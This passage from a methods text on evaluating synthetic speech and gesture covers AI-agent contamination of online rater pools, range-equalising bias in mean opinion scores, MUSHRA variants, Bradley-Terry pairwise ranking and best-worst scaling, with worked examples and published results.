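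MTurk respondents have shown far more signs of AI use than Prolific respondents. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on both platforms and looked for signs of AI use, mainly copying and pasting. They flagged 8% of respondents on Prolific and 84% on MTurk. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, compared seven sources of respondents. The share who failed at least one of five tests for AI agents ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk, against 2.4% of people who took the survey in person. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

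These figures include some people who behaved oddly without using an agent. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) used a stricter detector in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* and found signs of automation in 11–16% of MTurk responses and in at most 1% on every other platform. These responses looked more like old-fashioned scripts than modern AI. Differences between platforms in how carefully people answered were several times more important. However, Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study and built the detector, which outside researchers cannot examine.

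AI use is harder to detect in a rating test than in a written survey, because a rater who clicks a number has no text to paste. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, warns that careful, coherent answers no longer show that a person gave them, since AI agents pass nearly all the usual tests. Some newer tests also exclude real people. Zhang and colleagues tried 12 and found that more than 16% of the people they watched in person failed some of them. The most effective test examined how respondents typed, so a rating study could use it by adding one short written question.

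Asking people not to use AI is easy and may help. When Xu and Malkin did so on Prolific, the number of people they flagged for suspected AI use fell from four in 50 to none, but the difference was not statistically significant. On MTurk they blocked copying and pasting, and 29% of respondents then gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions.

The effect on a comparison depends on how the false ratings arise. If one listener in ten clicks at random, A's lead of 0.2 shrinks to about 0.18, which makes a real difference harder to detect but doesn't create a false one. A chatbot may consistently rate one style of text higher, which can favour one system. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar systematic shift when they asked respondents how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. The average was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among people tested in person. After they removed the suspected AI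 responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

Raters are probably less likely to use a chatbot in listening tests than in text ratings, because pasting a paragraph into a chatbot is easier than playing it an audio clip, and someone who doesn't want to listen can click a rating anyway. In both kinds of test, capping the number of ratings per person limits how much one such rater can affect the results. Sehgal and colleagues found that 5% of the workers they studied accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. If everyone gives the same number of ratings, one such worker supplies 5% of the ratings in a panel of 20 and 1% in a panel of 100.

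## Dependence on the other systems in a test, and side-by-side comparison

A system's score depends on the other systems in the test, even when the panel of listeners is large and careful. Raters tend to use the whole scale whatever range of quality they hear, which researchers call range-equalising bias. If every voice in a test is good, the least good one can still score near the bottom.

A simple model with invented numbers shows what this does to scores. Suppose a score is three parts the listener's own impression of a system and one part the system's position in the test, where the worst system present counts as 1 and the best as 5:

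score = 0.75 × impression + 0.25 × position

Three systems, P, Q and R, give listeners impressions of 3.8, 4.2 and 4.6. In a test whose other systems range from terrible to perfect, the three systems' positions match these impressions, so their scores are also 3.8, 4.2 and 4.6. If listeners hear only P, Q and R, the positions become 1, 3 and 5.

| System | Score in the wide test | Score in the narrow test |
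|---|---|---|
| P | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Q | 4.20 | 3.90 |
| R | 4.60 | 4.70 |

The clips are the same, but P has lost 0.7 points, R has gained 0.1, and the gaps between neighbouring systems have doubled.

### The same clips in narrower tests

Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured this effect. They started from an earlier listening test of 187 sources of speech, including recordings of people and more than ten years of text-to-speech and voice conversion systems. They repeatedly kept the better half to create four new tests with 93, 46, 23 and 11 systems, using clips from the original test. The 200 new listeners were native English speakers, and each took part in only one of these tests. They rated overall quality from "very bad" to "very good".

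The table shows the largest fall in any system's score at each level. The last two columns cover only the 11 systems that appeared in every test, which form 55 pairs.

| Systems in the test | Largest fall from the original score | Significant differences among the top 11 | Correlation with original scores, top 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | – | 2 | – |
| 93 | 1.05 | 11 | 0.85 |
| 46 | 1.11 | 17 | 0.71 |
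| 23 | 0.89 | 25 | 0.67 |
| 11 | 1.28 | 25 | 0.42 |

In the original test, nobody gave a 1 to any clip from the top 11 systems. When listeners heard only those 11, they gave many 1s, although five of the 11 were recordings of people. Scores fell most for the lowest-ranked systems in each test and hardly changed for the highest-ranked. The largest rise was 0.15, for a professional audiobook reader.

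Listeners only partly spread their scores to fill the scale. Even in the test with the narrowest range of voices, they chose high scores more often than low ones, so their scores still partly reflected the voices' absolute quality.

Luck or the change of panel could explain part of the fall. Cooper and Yamagishi chose systems by their original scores, and a system that had been lucky the first time would drop on a retest anyway. But each original score averaged 304 ratings from different listeners, so luck could explain perhaps a tenth of a point. The change of panel is harder to rule out. The best evidence against it is one system from the 2011 Blizzard Challenge, which fell by 0.89 when rated among 23 systems and by 1.28 among 11. Both panels were native English speakers, so the further fall of 0.39 probably comes mostly from the narrower range, though only 24 people took the smallest test.

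The narrower tests also separated good systems better. In the smallest test, the number of significant differences rose from 2 to 25, but some of that increase may be spurious because each listener rated 16 clips per system and the significance test treated those ratings as independent. The test with 93 systems is better evidence because each listener rated only two clips per system. Each system had fewer than half as many ratings as in the original test, yet the number of significant differences among the top 11 rose from 2 to 11.

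The falling correlations are less worrying than they look, because the original test had separated only two pairs among the top 11 systems, and both pairs kept their order. The only systems that changed places were ones the original test had not separated.

Cooper and Yamagishi advise researchers who want to find small differences to test systems of similar quality, and to expect low scores for the worst of these systems, even if it is good. Including very weak systems can make those differences harder to find. *The DeepZen Speech Synthesis System for Blizzard Challenge 2023* (2023) reports that two baseline systems in that challenge scored so low that they somewhat compressed the scale for the best systems.

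### Old voices beside new ones

A system's scores also drop when it is tested beside better systems. Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022), in *Back to the Future*, took the best representative of each older technology from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge and tested it again beside four modern neural systems. The modern systems sounded more natural, and the older ones scored a full point lower than in 2013. Cooper and Yamagishi add that the three older systems kept their order but a significant difference between two of them disappeared, as one would expect when better voices take the top of the scale and compress the scores below.

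The two tests were nine years apart, so listeners may also have raised their standards after hearing better synthetic speech in daily life. Le Maguer, Harte and King published a longer follow-up study in 2024. *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a summary from ADAPT, the Irish research centre where two of them worked, describes four experiments based on the 2013 challenge. Scores were sensitive to the presence of both worse and better systems, which supports the explanation that the competing voices affected the score. But higher standards would also lower an old voice's score, so anyone comparing new and old scores has to consider both effects.

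Cooper and Yamagishi note that Tacotron 2, a well-known text-to-speech system, scored 4.53 in its original 2018 paper, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. The other systems in each test may explain some of the decline, but nobody can say how much, because the tests also differed in listeners, sentences, training data and much else.

If one system scores 4.2 in one paper and another scores 4.0 in a second paper, a reader therefore knows almost nothing about which is better, because the choice of competitors alone can move a score by about 1. Differences between systems can't be compared directly across tests either. An improvement of 0.5 over a baseline may be the same audible difference as an improvement of 0.25 in a test with a wider range of quality. For the same reason, Cooper (2025) warns in *Progress and Challenges in DNN-based Objective Quality Assessment of Synthesized Speech*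 that researchers who train programs to predict mean opinion scores cannot simply combine ratings from separate tests.

Results from two papers are somewhat easier to compare if both tests include the same older system and the same human recordings. If one paper's new system beats the older system and the other paper's loses to it, the first is probably better. If both beat it, their scores don't show which is better, and someone has to test the two together.

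### Several stimuli on one page

In a MUSHRA test, listeners rate several versions of a clip on sliders. The versions include muffled anchors and a copy of the original, which are meant to set the two ends of the scale. These help but do not remove the bias. In an earlier study that Cooper and Yamagishi describe, researchers kept the anchors constant and varied the other clips, and the scores still depended on whether there were more good clips or bad ones.

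The 2023 Blizzard Challenge used both formats for its strongest entries. *MuLanTTS* (2023), Microsoft's paper on its own system, reports a mean opinion score of 4.3 for the system and 4.4 for the human recordings. The system scored 75 out of 100 on the MUSHRA sliders, and the recordings scored 94. The gap was 2.5% of the scale's range in the first test and 19% in the second.

The sliders may have shown a real difference that the five-point scale had hidden, because weak baselines took up the lower end of that scale and most ratings were crowded near the top. But MUSHRA listeners also hear the original recording and know that one of the clips is a copy of it, so they have reason to look for the copy, rate it highly and mark down any clip that differs from it. Marking down differences is fair for an audio codec, a program that compresses sound and should reproduce the original, but a synthetic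 voice may read the line differently and just as well.

*Rethinking MUSHRA* examined this problem in tests of Hindi and Tamil speech, in which nearly 500 listeners gave 246,000 ratings. It found two weaknesses, the reference-matching bias and a lack of clear guidance on how to weigh, say, a mispronounced word against a flat intonation. Synthetic speech got fairer scores when the test no longer identified the human recording as the reference. In a second version, listeners received detailed guidelines, and their ratings varied less from person to person. The two changes can be combined in one test.

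Reducing variation between raters does not always make a test more reliable. If guidelines halve the noise but also make listeners ignore half of what distinguishes the systems, the test is no better at telling the systems apart. Guidelines also set in advance how much each fault counts, and customers may weigh the faults differently.

The first GENEA Challenge used a similar page for its videos, called HEMVIP ("human evaluation of multiple videos in parallel"). It has no labelled reference because many different gestures can suit the same sentence. Watching eight figures at once is harder than switching between sounds, and playing eight ten-second clips takes at least 80 seconds, not counting the time to compare them.

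The main practical limit of the format is the number of systems on a page. The ITU standard recommends at most 12 stimuli and ideally seven. *MUSHRA-1S* (Lechler and Balić, 2025) recommends five or six for online tests, to avoid fatigue. A team with 20 systems has to divide them among several pages, so systems on different pages are rated against different competitors.

### One system against fixed neighbours

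Lechler and Balić of Cisco proposed a way around the limit. In their variant, each test covers a single system, which listeners always rate beside the same anchor and reference, so competing systems cannot influence its score.

A linear rescaling can then align separate tests. Suppose the anchor scored 30 and the reference 90 in the first test. In a later test they scored 40 and 95, and a new codec scored 73. The new codec is 33/55, or 60%, of the way from the anchor to the reference, which corresponds to 30 + 0.6 × 60 = 66 in the first test. This assumes that listeners stretch the scale evenly between the anchor and the reference.

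To check their variant of MUSHRA, Lechler and Balić rated codecs on 100 clips of clean speech using the variant, ordinary MUSHRA and single ratings on a five-point scale. The results depended on how similar the codecs were.

- Three versions of one codec, easy to tell apart: all three methods gave the same order.
- Four codecs of medium to high quality: both kinds of MUSHRA test found a significant difference between two similar codecs that the five-point ratings missed. Scores from the new variant stayed within 0.53 points of ordinary MUSHRA.
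- Four codecs of high quality, with a fairly good anchor: the five-point ratings could not separate any codec from its neighbour in the ranking. Scores from the new variant did not differ significantly from ordinary MUSHRA.

The five-point ratings had eight responses per clip, while the other formats had a minimum of six. Their failure to distinguish the best codecs is therefore good evidence of a ceiling effect in the format, rather than a shortage of listeners.

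One result counts against the variant. When Lechler and Balić used a worse anchor with the four best codecs, Stablecodec scored below ESC, and a rerun confirmed this. Stablecodec scored higher in ordinary MUSHRA and in the variant with the better anchor. Lechler and Balić suspect that the worse anchor's particular distortion caused the reversal, but they cannot explain why the five-point ratings showed it too. Using the same comparison stimuli makes scores more comparable over time, but the choice of stimuli can still decide which of two close systems ranks higher.

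They also treat ordinary MUSHRA as the ground truth, so their results measure how closely the other methods match it, not which ranking most people would agree with.

### Pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Raters making a pairwise comparison don't need to agree on what a score of 4 means. In earlier evidence, raters agreed more about gestures when making pairwise choices, and direct comparisons of voices gave more repeatable results than the differences between separate scores.

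The answers are wins and losses, and researchers need a model to turn them into a ranking. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system X a rating R_X such that

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_Y − R_X) / 400))

The constants 10 and 400 come from the Elo ratings of chess players and only set the units. Two systems with equal ratings should each win half the time, and a system rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of the time. The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 to every rating would not change them.

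In the first round of the gesture benchmark run by Nagy and colleagues, human motion had a rating of 1133 for realism and the best model, ConvoFusion, had 1102. The model's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((1133 − 1102) / 400)) = 1 / (1 + 10^0.0775) = 1 / 2.195 = 0.46

Raters should therefore prefer ConvoFusion's motion to a real person's in about 46% of silent comparisons. At the other end, DiffuseStyleGesture's rating of 701 implies that it would win 8% of them. Seamless, the model added later, is about seven rating points behind human motion and is expected to win 49%.

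Nagy and colleagues fitted all ratings at once, choosing the values that made the whole set of votes most likely. Their ratings therefore don't depend on the order of the votes, unlike chess ratings, which change after every game.

Nagy and colleagues again counted each clear preference twice and each tie as half a win for each side, so these percentages are not plain shares of votes. Suppose 100 people compare X with Y. Thirty find X clearly better, 20 find X slightly better, 10 call it a tie, and 40 find Y slightly better. X has 60 + 20 + 5 = 85 wins and Y has 40 + 5 = 45, so X's share is 65%. If every preference counted once, it would be 55%.

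Asking raters how strongly they prefer one clip may also make their answers depend on the other systems in the test again. A rater who has just seen a figure's hand pass through its chest may call the difference between the next two clips slight, while a rater who has seen only good motion may call the same difference clear. Range-equalising bias has much less effect on a plain choice between two clips.

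### The number of pairs

With n systems there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of n. The table shows how many comparisons a full test would need if a single listener judged every pair on 20 sentences.

| Systems | Pairs | Single ratings | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 80 | 120 |
| 8 | 28 | 160 | 560 |
| 20 | 190 | 400 | 3,800 |

Each choice also involves two clips instead of one. Cooper gives this growth as a reason researchers often avoid pairwise tests, even though these tests separate systems better than mean opinion scores do.

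With the Bradley-Terry model, raters can skip some pairs of systems, because the model estimates the missing results by multiplying odds. If A beats B 60% of the time, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If B beats C 75% of the time, the odds are 3. The model then predicts odds of 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 for A against C, which is a win rate of 82%.

Such a prediction is less precise than a direct comparison. With 200 independent votes on each of the two tested pairs, the 82% has a margin of error of about ±6 percentage points. If all 400 votes had been used to compare A with C directly, the margin would be about ±4. Indirect prediction still saves votes when the team wants to know about all three pairs. It fails if the systems fall into two groups with no comparison between them, because the model cannot place one group relative to the other.

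A computer can also choose pairs as the votes come in, dropping those whose order is already clear and using the remaining votes for close ones. In the gesture benchmark, comparisons with AMUSE and DiffuseStyleGesture stopped early because both were far behind. Their ratings therefore have wide margins of error, but their places in the ranking are clear.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

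The chain works only if preferences fit a single scale, and they may not. Suppose three listeners rank three voices as follows.

| Listener | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Each listener ranks the three voices consistently, but two of the three listeners prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preferences are therefore not transitive, and no ranking of the voices agrees with all three votes. This can happen when voices are good in different ways, for example if A has the clearest sound, B the liveliest intonation and C the warmest tone.

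Listeners might prefer voice A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives the voices the same rating and predicts a 50% win rate in every pair. Someone reading the ratings could conclude that listeners cannot tell the voices apart, even though they have a moderate preference in every pair.

Missing pairs make this worse. If nobody compares C with A, the model multiplies the odds for the other two pairs (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25) and predicts that A beats C 69% of the time, when the real figure is 40%. The ranking then depends on which pair the researchers left out, and they can't detect the problem from the remaining votes.

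A team can look for this by collecting at least a few comparisons of every pair and checking the observed win rates against the predicted ones. If they differ by more than chance allows, the team should publish the table of win rates with the ranking. Average ratings never produce a circle, because numbers always have an order, but they can hide one. If the three listeners above rated their first, second and third choices 5, 4 and 3, every voice would average 4.

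### Best-worst scaling

In best-worst scaling, a rater hears several clips and picks the best and the worst. With four clips, these two choices settle five of the six pairs, because the best beats the other three and the middle two beat the worst. Only the order of the middle two remains unknown. However, the rater has to keep four clips in mind.

Wells, Aldana Blanco and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental evaluation of MOS, AB and BWS listening test designs*, compared best-worst scaling with single ratings and paired comparisons on speech from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge. They concluded that the three formats were broadly equally valid. Single ratings, often chosen for their convenience, may not have been the fastest or easiest for listeners. Best-worst scaling was efficient in theory, but listeners seemed to like it less.

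The finding of equal validity is a reason not to overrate side-by-side comparisons, but it probably applies best to systems that differ as much as those of 2013 did. Lechler and Balić's results support this, since single ratings failed only when the codecs were close.

### What a comparison leaves out

Pairwise choices show which of two systems is better, but not whether either is good. A voice that wins 70% of comparisons may be the better of two excellent voices or the better of two that customers would find unacceptable.

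Including human recordings as one of the systems gives the ratings a reference point. A model that wins 46% of its comparisons with human motion is rated nearly as good as that motion, whatever the other models are like. This reference point is only as good as the recordings, and it doesn't help when human performance is the wrong standard, as it may be for a toy robot.

Side-by-side comparison can also exaggerate small differences. If system A has a faint hiss that system B lacks, listeners who hear the two in succession may choose B nine times in ten, even though someone who heard only A would never notice the hiss. People who use a voice assistant or watch an animated character seldom have another version to compare it with, so their experience is closer to rating a single clip than to choosing between two.

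Single ratings are more useful than their critics sometimes suggest. Listeners in Cooper and Yamagishi's narrowest test still tended to give high scores, so the ratings carried some information about absolute quality. A win rate can't show whether a voice meets a practical threshold, such as being acceptable for train announcements. The spread of ratings can also reveal that a system is usually good but occasionally terrible, which a win rate hides.

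A team that needs an absolute judgement can limit the influence of other systems by having each listener rate only one system. Listeners may still spread their ratings of that system's clips across the whole scale, and they will bring expectations from voices heard elsewhere. Because different listeners rate each system, differences in leniency no longer cancel out when systems are compared, so the team needs more listeners. This design is suitable for evaluating one product but is a poor way to choose between two similar ones.

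### Choosing a format

Pairwise choices are usually best for comparing two to four systems of similar quality, because there are few pairs, the question is easy, and ratings can't bunch at the top of a scale. They also suit video, where a viewer can hardly compare more than two moving figures at a time, and public rankings that add new systems over the years. Such a ranking should keep comparing new systems with several old ones, so that no system's place depends on a single chain of comparisons.

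Rating with sliders on one page suits about four to seven versions of the same sound. The ratings show how far apart the versions are as well as their order, and one page replaces many pairwise comparisons. Sliders work best when there is a correct original, as with codecs. For synthetic speech, the team should include the human recording without labelling it as the reference, unless the aim is to match that recording.

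Single ratings are the practical choice when many systems differ clearly, when the stimuli are too long to compare from memory, such as whole conversations, or when the question is whether a system reaches an acceptable level. The team should choose the other systems in the test deliberately and name them all, because a reader cannot interpret a score of 3.9 without knowing what else the listeners heard.

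The formats also work in sequence. In the 2023 Blizzard Challenge, listeners first rated all the systems, including 18 entries in the main task, one clip at a time. Only the best three or four then went into a MUSHRA test. The first stage gave every system a rough position, and the amount of listening it required grew only in proportion to the number of systems. The second stage concentrated listening on the few systems that the first had not clearly separated.
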